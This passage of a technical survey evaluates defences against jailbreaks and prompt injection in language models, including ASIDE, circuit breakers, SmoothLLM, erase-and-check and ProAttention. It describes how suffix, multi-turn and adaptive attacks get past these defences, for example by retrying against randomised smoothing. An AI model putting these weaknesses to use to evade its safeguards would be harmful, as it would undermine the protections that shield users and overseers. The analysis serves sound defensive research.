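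The application has to mark which text is data. An email program can do this easily because the source of each piece of text is known, but a general chatbot often cannot, since users mix instructions and data in one message. The developer must also fine-tune the model to teach it what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no attacks among them, and tested only single exchanges.

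ASIDE was compared with a standard model that had the same training and used special tokens to mark the data. In one test, a model scored well if it followed an unrelated instruction placed among its instructions but ignored the same instruction placed in the data. Across six open models, ASIDE raised this separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, with little change in answer quality.

It also reduced prompt injection. The table shows average success rates for attacks hidden in data, in per cent:

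| Test set | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45.0 | 36.0 |

On the out-of-distribution set, nearly all of ASIDE's average improvement came from two of the six models, Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four averaged 50% without ASIDE and 49% with it. When users attacked the instructions directly, ASIDE lowered attack success rates by about nine points on two test sets, by three on another and not at all on a fourth.

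Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation itself was responsible by giving the injected text ordinary instruction embeddings in a model trained with ASIDE. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often, so the rotation helps against prompt injection. It has no obvious way to stop a plain jailbreak, because correctly marking a harmful request as an instruction gives the model no reason to refuse it.

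### Can a model separate instructions from data without such marks?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that a standard model can never do so perfectly. They want a model's refusals and tool use to depend only on what untrusted text means. Rewriting a request in another encoding or adding a meaningless suffix should make no difference. They argue in three steps:

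1. Instructions and untrusted text share the same embeddings, so no detector that reads only the model's internal representations can always tell them apart.
2. Attention carries untrusted text into the computation that decides whether to refuse.
3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, but a request has endless equivalent wordings, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

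For the first step, they use a standard result from statistics. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible detector makes errors at a rate of

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. They overlap at the level of single tokens, as between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in user messages, depending on the tokeniser.

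But a model processes tokens in context, and its later layers can represent the same word differently depending on where it appears. For those layers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, where system prompts and user messages differ most in the early-middle layers and less towards the end. Their statistic measures how different two distributions are and cannot establish how much they overlap. Zverev and colleagues found that, after a few layers, even standard models represent instructions and data differently enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart reliably. Reliable separation can still be imperfect, so this result does not refute the claim, but it makes the first step less damaging in practice.

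The third step shows only that finite training cannot prove a model safe, which is a weaker result than the impossibility that Pant and colleagues claim. It does not show that every model must fail, since a model that refused every request would meet the condition, though it would be useless.

In their own experiment, they tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and wording of the refusals, which shows that it affected the computation. Earlier work on GCG suffixes provides the evidence that meaningless text can cause the most serious failure, turning a refusal into an answer.

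Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE from their result because an attacker cannot forge the rotation. This exemption seems too generous. The rotation marks where text came from, but attention still carries that text into the model's decision about whether to refuse, and training covers only some wordings. In the tests of hidden attacks, injections succeeded against ASIDE in 5% to 36% of cases on average. The other exempt designs are stricter because they process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block attention between the two, or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

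*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists marked regions of text and attention that accounts for a text's source as research directions. Its main point is that such labels should actually control what untrusted text can do. Even perfect separation of trusted and untrusted text would not fully prevent jailbreaks, because a chatbot has to let the user's request influence its decision to refuse, and so must still recognise a harmful request in any wording.

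### Defences that change only the weights

Retraining can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks without changing the operations it runs. One example is circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the developer pushes the model's internal activations for harmful answers away from their original direction and keeps those for harmless text close to where they were. When an attack leads the model towards a harmful answer, the changed activations are meant to disrupt the answer.

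With this method, the developer can train a small set of additional weights and then merge them into the existing ones. Each token then takes the same number of operations as before. The number of operations per answer can still change slightly if the retrained model writes longer or shorter answers.

A defence that adds no operations at inference can still be weak. Pant and colleagues cite work by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) in which Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, succeeded against circuit breakers in 54.2% of cases.

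Training also takes time and can damage the model. Obidov and colleagues compared AttentionSwitch with ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same 30 examples. Fine-tuning all the weights took 153 seconds on average, LoRA (which trains only small added matrices) took 107, and AttentionSwitch took 63. The fully fine-tuned models refused 96% of attacks but answered only 25% of harmless prompts. The LoRA models answered 68% of harmless prompts and the AttentionSwitch models 98%. Thirty examples are far fewer than a developer would normally use, so these results show how fine-tuning can fail with little data but are weak evidence of its usual training time or quality.

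### Operation counts on the same model

The table gives the calculated operations per token, in billions, for the 7-billion-parameter model described above, and the percentage increase over the undefended model. The SmoothLLM row is based on ten copies and a keyword judge.

| Design | 600 tokens of context | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Training before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.5 | 17.4 | 30.0 | None |
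| Circuit breakers and other weight-only defences | 13.5 (+0%) | 17.4 (+0%) | 30.0 (+0%) | Fine-tuning |
| ASIDE | 13.5 (under +0.01%) | 17.4 (under +0.01%) | 30.0 (under +0.01%) | Fine-tuning |
| AttentionSwitch, prompt tokens only | 13.5 (under +0.01%) | 17.4 (under +0.01%) | 30.0 (under +0.01%) | About 26,000 new parameters |
| Attention Sharpening | 13.5 (under +1%) | 17.4 (under +1%) | 30.0 (under +1%) | None, but the temperature needs tuning |
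| ProAttention, K = 3, by the 1 + 2K formula | 14.3 (+6%) | 27.9 (+60%) | 71.9 (+140%) | None, but the threshold needs tuning |
| ProAttention, K = 3, as in the published code | 14.5 (+7%) | 30.0 (+72%) | 80.3 (+168%) | None, but the threshold needs tuning |
| SmoothLLM, N = 10 | 135 (+900%) | 174 (+900%) | 300 (+900%) | None |

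## What certified guarantees prove and what they assume

SmoothLLM with ten copies needs far more compute at inference than ProAttention or a weight-only defence. A mathematical guarantee, which made randomised smoothing attractive for images, could justify the extra compute. The guarantee's value depends on which attacks it covers and what the proof assumes about those attacks.

### The certificate for images

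Suppose a classifier gives its most common label to a share p_A of the noisy copies of an image, and gives no other label to more than a share p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the label that the smoothed classifier returns. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve: 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With only two labels the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so noise of strength 0.5 and a p_A of 90% give a radius of 0.64. For comparison, a change of size 1.0 could move one pixel value across its whole range, or ten values across about a third of it.

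The proof is based on the worst case among all classifiers that label 90% of the noisy copies correctly. For a given change, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to that change. A change of size d lowers this classifier's share of correct labels from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than 1.28σ. Every other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least that share, so the proof needs no assumption about how the network works.

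The guarantee requires a reliable lower limit for p_A, which takes many samples to establish. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n), which is 50.1% for ten copies, 71% for twenty and 93% for a hundred. Ten unanimous copies therefore certify a radius of only 0.003σ, while a radius of about 4σ takes about 100,000 copies. With that many copies, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.0.

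### Why prompts are harder

The distance between two prompts has to be measured in changed characters or tokens, which requires a different proof. The attacker's changes are also large. GCG suffixes made up more than half of the average attacked prompt for Llama 2, and noise strong enough to disrupt such a suffix would also destroy the request.

A certificate for a chatbot can only cover a judge's verdict, so an answer certified as "safe" may still be harmful if the judge is wrong. Ten or twenty copies are also too few to establish a useful probability for each prompt by sampling. SmoothLLM's guarantee avoids this problem by deriving the probability from an assumption about the attack.

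### Deriving SmoothLLM's guarantee

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails when k or more of the suffix's characters are changed, and succeeds otherwise. To derive the guarantee, they first calculate the probability α that a single altered copy is harmless, then the probability that the vote is safe.

Take a prompt of m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix. A swap picks M = qm characters at random, rounded down. The number X that fall in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

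P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) ÷ C(m, M)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (The published formula has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i), apparently by mistake.) A random replacement from an alphabet of 100 matches the original character with probability 0.01, so each selected character changes with probability 0.99. α is the sum of the probabilities of all cases in which at least k suffix characters change.

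For the average Llama 2 prompt and a 10% swap (M = 16), α is 99% for k = 5, 78% for k = 8, 60% for k = 9 and 39% for k = 10. Robey and colleagues plotted their guarantee for k = 2, 5 and 8, so their plot ends just before the steep part of the decline.

The vote is safe if at least half of the N copies are harmless. The copies are independent, so the probability of a safe vote is a binomial sum:

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

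With α = 0.8 and two copies, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8² = 0.96. The same sum gives the earlier figures for ten and twenty copies, which rise with more copies at α = 0.8 and fall at α = 0.4. These values of α are close to those for k = 8 and k = 10, so a two-character difference in k determines whether extra computation strengthens or weakens the guarantee. The defender can add more noise. Swapping 15% of the characters would raise α for k = 10 from 39% to 97%, but would also worsen answers to harmless prompts.

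Part of the benefit of using two copies is that a tie counts as a safe vote. One harmless copy out of two is therefore enough, while three copies need two harmless ones. With α = 0.8, the probability of a safe vote falls from 96% with two copies to 90% with three.

The arithmetic is sound, but the k-unstable assumption is very strong. It requires every suffix that differs from the attacker's suffix in k or more places to fail. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of the same length for the same request, and they differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. The definition also covers changes only to the suffix, but SmoothLLM alters the request too, so the proof implicitly assumes that changes to the request make no difference.

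Most importantly, the assumption is about the attack rather than the model. The guarantee does not cover suffixes that survive typing errors, so an attacker can search for one, and the defender cannot tell from a prompt whether the guarantee applies. The image certificate does not have this limitation, because it covers every change below a certain size, however the attacker found it.

### Repeated attempts

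The guarantee holds for one query at a time. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, an attack gets through with a probability of 0.64%. If the attacker sends it 100 times and the system draws new random changes each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0064)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 47%

Twenty copies reduce this to 5.5%, and keeping it below 1% takes 28. The attacker only has to keep retrying, with no new idea or knowledge of the defence. An operator could make the random changes depend on the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same result, but the attacker could then add a space and try again. Limiting the number of refused requests per account would help more, although the certificate is calculated without such limits.

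### Replacing the strict assumption with measurements

The k-unstable assumption predicts that attack success drops to zero at k changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this with GCG and PAIR attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests. Success declined gradually and followed a curve of the form

success rate = a × e^(−bk) + c

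The constant c is the success rate that remains no matter how many characters change. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fit gave a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and had a higher c, as expected for an attack that depends on meaning.

They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if an altered prompt still works with a probability of at most ε, given that at least k suffix characters have changed. The probability that one copy is harmless then has the lower bound

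α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

and the vote works as before. Setting ε to zero essentially restores the older guarantee.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve falls to 5% at k = 5.5, which rounds up to 6. The defence swaps 24 of the prompt's 240 characters, 100 of which are in the suffix. They conclude that ten copies are typically sufficient. By their own formula, however, α is at least 0.978 × 0.95 = 0.929, and two copies give a safe vote with a probability of 99.5%, so ten copies are five times as many as the target requires.

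The same target can be unattainable with a different type of noise. With patches, the fitted values are a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043, and the curve falls to 5% only at k = 28. A 10% patch covers only 24 characters, so this bound cannot certify anything at that ε.

When ε comes from a fitted curve, the proof guarantees less than it appears to, because the binomial formula is still exact but its input is an estimate from particular attacks on a particular model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that operators must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack, and they assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence. They also offer a tighter bound, which uses the fitted curve for copies with fewer than k changes and holds only if the curve is right.

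Another problem is that the definition applies to each suffix separately, whereas the measured success rate is an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one alteration in twenty, in which case a vote among ten copies would stop nearly all attacks. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives almost every alteration. Ten copies would then stop no more attacks than one copy does, and an attacker could reuse the suffixes that work. Reporting how often each suffix survives would show which case applies.

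### Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing

Lin and colleagues call their method, Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing, a guaranteed defence. It alters a share q of each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy using the seven operations of Semantic Smoothing, which it picks either at random or with a small trained network. It then takes a vote, and if at least half of the answers are refusals, it returns one of those refusals at random.

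Their theorem applies to any defence that votes in this way. Let α(q) be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy. The vote ends in a refusal with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

α(q) ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent yes-or-no results is likely to differ from its expected value. For 95% certainty with ten copies, α must be at least 89%. With two copies, α would have to be at least 137%, which is impossible for a probability.

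The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and rather loose for small N, although Lin and colleagues call it tight and present it as a requirement. The exact binomial sum gives 95% certainty with ten copies when α is at least 70%, and with two copies when α is at least 78%. An operator who relied on the theorem would run more copies than necessary.

To connect α with the amount of noise, q, the paper assumes that α is zero without noise and grows at least in proportion to q, so that α(q) ≥ Lq. It calls L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, and L here is the minimum rate at which the refusal rate rises with noise. At q = 5% with ten copies, 95% certainty would need an L of about 18, meaning that each percentage point of noise raises the refusal rate by at least 18 points. The paper also assumes that rewriting increases L, which is plausible for a GCG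 suffix but less so for an attack written in ordinary language.

The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent. The trained network chose the rewrites for both rewriting methods. AutoDAN-Turbo automatically combines several jailbreak strategies.

| | Undefended | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing | Disrupt-and-Rectify |
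|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transferred | 19.4 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| PAIR, transferred | 32 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, transferred | 60 | 53 | 46 | 38 |
| PAIR, adaptive | – | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Harmless instructions followed | 61.6 | 31.3 | 56.2 | 58.0 |

When Lin and colleagues left out the rewriting step, GCG succeeded in 10.3% of cases instead of 1.0%. In another test, with attacks that almost always worked on the undefended model, altering characters cut GCG's success rate to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR still succeeded at least 72% of the time. Altering words lowered PAIR's success rate to between 50% and 60%, but left GCG's at 17% to 26%. The method mixes the two because the defender does not know which attack to expect.

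Each prompt took 0.7 seconds with the single-run baseline, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. Lin and colleagues do not consider this a significant overhead, but the elevenfold increase with ten copies is large. Transferred GCG attacks succeeded in 49.4% of cases on the undefended model, 0.5% to 1.0% with two copies and 0% to 0.8% with ten. Two copies therefore offer the best trade-off between running time and protection, but the theorem guarantees nothing for that setting at the 95% level.

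### Limiting the number of changed tokens

Another kind of guarantee, closer to the one for images, limits what the attacker may change but doesn't assume anything about how fragile the attack is. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive such certificates for safety detectors, which only have to decide whether a prompt is harmful. The detector averages its verdicts on many altered copies of a prompt, and the certificate requires this average to stay above a threshold for every prompt within d token changes of the original.

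Random masking shows how a certified guarantee limits an attack's effect. Suppose the defence hides each token with a probability of 80%, and the attacker has replaced d tokens. All the replaced tokens are hidden in a fraction 0.8ᵈ of the copies, which therefore look the same as they would without the attack. The attack can lower the average verdict by at most 1 − 0.8ᵈ, which is 20 percentage points for one token, 36 for two and 49 for three.

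With a threshold of 50%, certifying one, two or three tokens requires the detector to recognise the original request in at least 70%, 86% or 98.8% of the masked copies, respectively. Under the sampling rule used for images, confirming those rates with 99.9% confidence takes at least 20, 46 or 573 copies, and the detector must recognise the request in every one. Certifying four tokens is impossible at this masking rate. Heavier masking would extend the radius, but the detector already receives only one token in five.

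For other kinds of noise, Chen and colleagues have to work out which altered texts a worst-case detector would get wrong. This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, they certified a GPT-4o detector with random token replacement against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For a Llama 3 8B detector, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a padded suffix region.

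Typical suffixes are about 20 tokens long, so most of the attacker's options lie outside these limits. Chen and colleagues attacked SmoothLLM with an improved version of GCG and suffixes of that length, and the models still refused in 62% to 68% of cases. The researchers doubt that the true robustness is this high, because randomness can keep the search from finding successful attacks. The certificates give a lower bound on robustness and the refusal rate under attack gives an upper bound, but the two are far apart.

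*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines this type of certificate with retraining. The method protects the structural part of the prompt and deletes random tokens from the rest. The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance that the deletions remove every token the attacker changed. The method also trains the model to answer incomplete prompts, much as image researchers train classifiers on noisy pictures. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model retained 94.1% utility on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for character-level methods. The fall in attack success was measured against particular attacks and is separate from the certificate. The utility result suggests that some one-time training can make smoothing less damaging.

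### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, delete tokens systematically instead of using random noise. For suffix attacks, their procedure runs a safety filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt.

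The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A filter that flags the original will therefore also flag the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. So the share of plain harmful requests that the filter flags is a lower limit on the share it flags under any such attack. This share was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task.

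The number of checks depends on where the attacker can insert text. For a prompt of n tokens, it grows in proportion to d for suffixes, to n × d for a single block anywhere in the prompt, to (nd)ᵏ for k blocks and to nᵈ for scattered tokens. For a prompt of 200 tokens, the counts are:

| Tokens inserted | As a suffix | As one block anywhere | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4 | 598 | 1.3 million |
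| Up to 6 | 7 | 1,186 | 85 billion |
| Up to 20 | 21 | 3,811 | more than 10²⁷ |

Each check runs the filter once, which takes much less compute than generating a full answer with a large model if the filter is small. The search stops at the first version found harmful, so an attack may need few checks, but an ordinary request must pass all of them. With DistilBERT on an A100 chip, checking for up to 20 adversarial tokens in one block took 0.3 seconds per harmless prompt. When the tokens could be scattered, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six. Those prompts averaged 14 tokens, so a long document would take far longer.

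The defence blocks a prompt if the filter flags any version of it, which makes the certificate strong but also increases over-refusal. For example, "How do I shoot a documentary?" looks more harmful without its last word. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 3,811 would block about 98%. Real errors overlap, so the increase should be slower. Kumar and colleagues found that the filters passed at least 97% of harmless prompts in suffix mode, but these prompts were short questions written by ChatGPT.

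Lin and colleagues got much worse results on detailed instructions. With erase-and-check, Qwen2.5 followed 34.4% of them, compared with 61.6% without a defence. GCG still succeeded in 10.3% of cases. This does not contradict the proof, because a filter may miss the original request or a suffix may exceed the limit. The certificate does not cover attacks that reword the request, because deleting tokens cannot then recover the original.

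A majority vote over the same shortened prompts would avoid some false alarms, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. They also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts, which caught over 90% of GCG attacks in less than 0.03 seconds. They claim no certificate for this method because the sample has only a 30% chance of including the one shortened prompt that the proof relies on.

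### Are there certificates for built-in defences?

For ProAttention, Hou and colleagues prove only that the loss (the total penalty) never rises from one step to the next. The theorem treats the tokens as fixed, including any written by an attacker, and it would also hold for a model that answered every harmful request. A certificate would require a limit on how far a suffix can move the average, an analysis of how that movement carries through all the later layers, and a proof that the model still refuses.

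The nearest thing to a certificate for an architecture concerns a small classifier. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies state space models, which read tokens one at a time and keep a running summary called the state. At each step, the model multiplies the old state by a matrix A and adds the new token's embedding multiplied by a matrix B. If an attacker can shift every number in every embedding by at most δ, the state can move by at most

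δ‖B‖ ÷ (1 − ‖A‖)

provided that ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, is below 1. Old disturbances then fade faster than new ones accumulate. With δ = 0.01 and ‖B‖ = 1, the limit is 0.1 for ‖A‖ = 0.9 and 1.0 for ‖A‖ = 0.99. If this much movement cannot push the final score across the decision boundary, the label is certain. Training that penalised a larger ‖A‖ raised the certified share of toxic-comment examples from 41% to 59%.

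This proof covers only a simple linear classifier. Thapliyal also built a jailbreak detector with about 54,000 parameters, which reads a language model's embeddings and takes about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It detected 99.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, but the proof does not cover it, and a plain logistic regression on the same embeddings did as well or better. The attacks the proof assumes are also unrealistic for text. An attacker replaces or adds whole tokens, which can move embeddings much further than a small δ, and a suffix makes the input longer. The detector runs alongside the language model and does not change how it answers. Nobody appears to have published a jailbreak certificate for an architectural defence of a full language model.

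### The guarantees compared

| Method | Attacks covered | Main assumption | Guarantee | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Any change smaller than R | None about the classifier | Same label, with 99.9% confidence | About 100,000 classifier runs |
| SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues) | k-unstable suffixes | k changed characters always stop the attack | 99.4% safe votes per query if α = 0.8 | 10 answers |
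| (k, ε) version (Kumarappan and Mehrotra) | Non-adaptive suffixes like those measured | At most ε survive k or more changes | 99.5% safe votes in the worked example | 2 answers |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify (Lin and colleagues) | Attacks whose altered copies the model usually refuses | α of at least 89% | 95% safe votes per query | 31 for a harmless request, with a model as judge |
| Token masking at 80% (method of Chen and colleagues) | Up to 3 replaced tokens | The detector recognises 98.8% of masked copies | Detector still flags the prompt, with 99.9% confidence | At least 573 detector runs |
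| Erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues) | Suffixes of up to 20 tokens | The filter flags the plain request | Filter always flags the attacked prompt | 21 filter runs |
| Linear state space classifier (Thapliyal) | Embedding shifts of up to δ | ‖A‖ below 1 and a large enough margin | Same label | 1 classifier run and a calculation of the limits |
| ProAttention (Hou and colleagues) | None | – | The attention loss never rises | 1 slower model run |

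## Experiments that test robust attention and smoothing side by side

ProAttention has no certificate against jailbreaks, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In 2024, Hou and colleagues tested ProAttention and SmoothLLM on the same attacked prompts, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

### Suffixes prepared on the undefended model

Hou and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that worked on ordinary Vicuna, then gave the same prompts to the defended versions. The harmful requests came from AdvBench. A keyword search classed an answer as safe if it contained any of ten phrases, including "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an".

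ProAttention used the Huber penalty with ten different thresholds δ. A token loses influence once its distance from the average exceeds δ, so a smaller δ changes the model more. For SmoothLLM, q is the percentage of characters swapped in each copy. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, including combinations of both defences:

| | No smoothing | q = 1% | q = 3% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
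| Ordinary attention | 91.8 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 0.9 |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| δ = 0.2 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| δ = 0.3 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| δ = 0.4 | 30.9 | 21.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| δ = 0.5 | 36.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| δ = 0.8 | 61.8 | 40.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| δ = 1.0 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| δ = 1.5 | 74.5 | 60.0 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| δ = 2.0 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
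| δ = 3.0 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 31.8 | 7.3 |

At its strongest setting (δ = 0.1), ProAttention alone cut the attack success rate from 91.8% to 1.8%, and SmoothLLM alone cut it to 0.9%. ProAttention's protection weakened steadily as δ rose, and at the paper's default of δ = 1.0, 70% of attacks still worked. That trend makes it unlikely that the result at δ = 0.1 was due to chance, but Hou and colleagues chose that setting using the same prompts on which they report the result.

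SmoothLLM did worse with the other two kinds of noise:

| | q = 1% | q = 3% | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions, ordinary attention | 79.1 | 44.5 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Patches, ordinary attention | 71.8 | 57.3 | 39.1 | 21.8 | 14.5 |
| Either, with ProAttention at δ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

SmoothLLM matched ProAttention's best result only with swaps at 5% or insertions at 15%. Patches let through many more attacks at every level tested.

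Light smoothing helped most versions of ProAttention. With δ = 0.3, swapping 1% of the characters reduced the attack success rate from 21.8% to 2.7%, while ordinary Vicuna with the same swaps had a rate of 71.8%. Combining a moderate δ with light noise might harm ordinary answers less than either defence at a strong setting, but Hou and colleagues did not measure this. The combination can also be worse than smoothing alone. With 5% swaps, one attack succeeded on ordinary Vicuna and eight on ProAttention with δ = 3.0.

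### A difference of one prompt

AdvBench contains 520 requests, but every percentage in the two tables above corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 110. The undefended model failed on 101 of them, ProAttention at δ = 0.1 on two (1.8%), and SmoothLLM with 5% swaps on one (0.9%), so the results for these two defences differ by a single prompt.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 6.4% for ProAttention and 0.02% to 5.0% for SmoothLLM. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the interval for the difference runs from 3.4 percentage points in ProAttention's favour to 5.5 in SmoothLLM's, so the experiment cannot show which defence stops more of these attacks.

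At least one prompt counted as a jailbreak in every setting, and exactly one did in 25 of the combinations tested. It was probably the same prompt each time, because a random failure would sometimes have disappeared. Vicuna may have refused it in words that were not on the judge's list, or the request may have been mild enough for it to answer anyway.

### Did the model still give good answers?

Hou and colleagues do not report how well Vicuna answered harmless questions with ProAttention, at any setting, or with SmoothLLM. This gap matters as much as the small sample, because under a keyword judge a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

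The judge would usually count garbled text as a jailbreak, because such text rarely contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". At δ = 0.1, the replies to 108 of 110 prompts contained one of the judge's listed phrases, which suggests that the model could still write recognisable refusals. But the listed phrase "As an" can also appear in an ordinary answer, and the result does not show whether the model also refused harmless requests.

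Such a small δ could hurt accuracy. For distances greater than δ, the Huber penalty behaves like the ℓ1 penalty, which uses the distance itself instead of its square. At δ = 0.1, the two may be almost the same in practice. Hou and colleagues found that the ℓ1 penalty reduced accuracy too much on LLaMA, the model Vicuna was fine-tuned from.

Their evidence that Huber preserves accuracy also comes partly from much larger thresholds. On T5, a 770-million-parameter language model, they tried δ between 3 and 9, and accuracy on unattacked text was 92% to 95%, compared with 89% without ProAttention. On Vicuna, δ = 3.0 barely stopped any jailbreaks. Distances differ in scale between models, so the same δ may protect one model more strongly than another. Still, no published result shows that a single setting on Vicuna gives both good ordinary answers and strong jailbreak resistance.

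### Attacks aimed at ProAttention

Hou and colleagues also ran GCG directly on the defended model, so that the search could adapt the suffix to ProAttention. They report results for 12 to 20 "attack queries", which are probably search steps that each try many candidate suffixes, because GCG could hardly work with 20 single calls. The table shows attack success rates in per cent at some of these query counts. The last column gives the average reduction over all nine counts, in percentage points.

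| | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 61.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 87.4 | – |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.3 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 6.0 |
| δ = 0.5 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| δ = 0.7 | 50.7 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 74.0 | 82.4 | 9.7 |
| "Best" | 50.7 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 74.0 | 78.6 | 10.4 |

The "best" row takes the lowest success rate in each column, which comes from δ = 0.7 up to step 18 and from δ = 0.3 after that. No one could deploy this combination, because a defender has to choose δ without knowing how long the attacker will search. The paper's abstract gives the average gain as 10.4%, but the best single setting achieved 9.7 points. To their credit, Hou and colleagues put the modest 10.4% figure in the abstract instead of the 90-point fall under transferred attacks.

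ProAttention mainly delayed the attack. With δ = 0.7, the success rate at step 20 was about the same as the undefended model's at step 17. With δ = 0.3, the delay was about four steps. The success rate was still rising at step 20 in every row, and an attacker could continue for much longer. Hu and colleagues, in a later study of attention, ran GCG for 2,000 steps.

The percentages are consistent with samples of 207 prompts for the undefended model and 103, 102 and 227 for the three values of δ, so some of the differences could come from easier or harder prompts. At step 20, the reduction from 87.4% to 78.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 18 points. At step 16, the reduction with δ = 0.7 was 11.3 points, with an interval of about 3 to 20, so ProAttention probably gives some protection against a short adaptive attack.

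The adaptive test did not include δ = 0.1, the setting that did best against transferred suffixes. This setting might have done better than the others, since it changes attention more, but the results at δ = 0.3 give reason for doubt. At δ = 0.3, the defence reduced the success rate by 70 points against transferred suffixes but by less than nine points against adaptive ones at step 20.

A likely reason is that GCG fits a suffix closely to the calculations of one network. Any change to those calculations can break the suffix, even if the changed model is just as easy to attack from scratch. Hou and colleagues could have tested this with a control, such as a lightly fine-tuned Vicuna with ordinary attention. If the old suffixes had failed on that model too, much of ProAttention's apparent advantage would have come from being different from the model the suffixes were optimised against.

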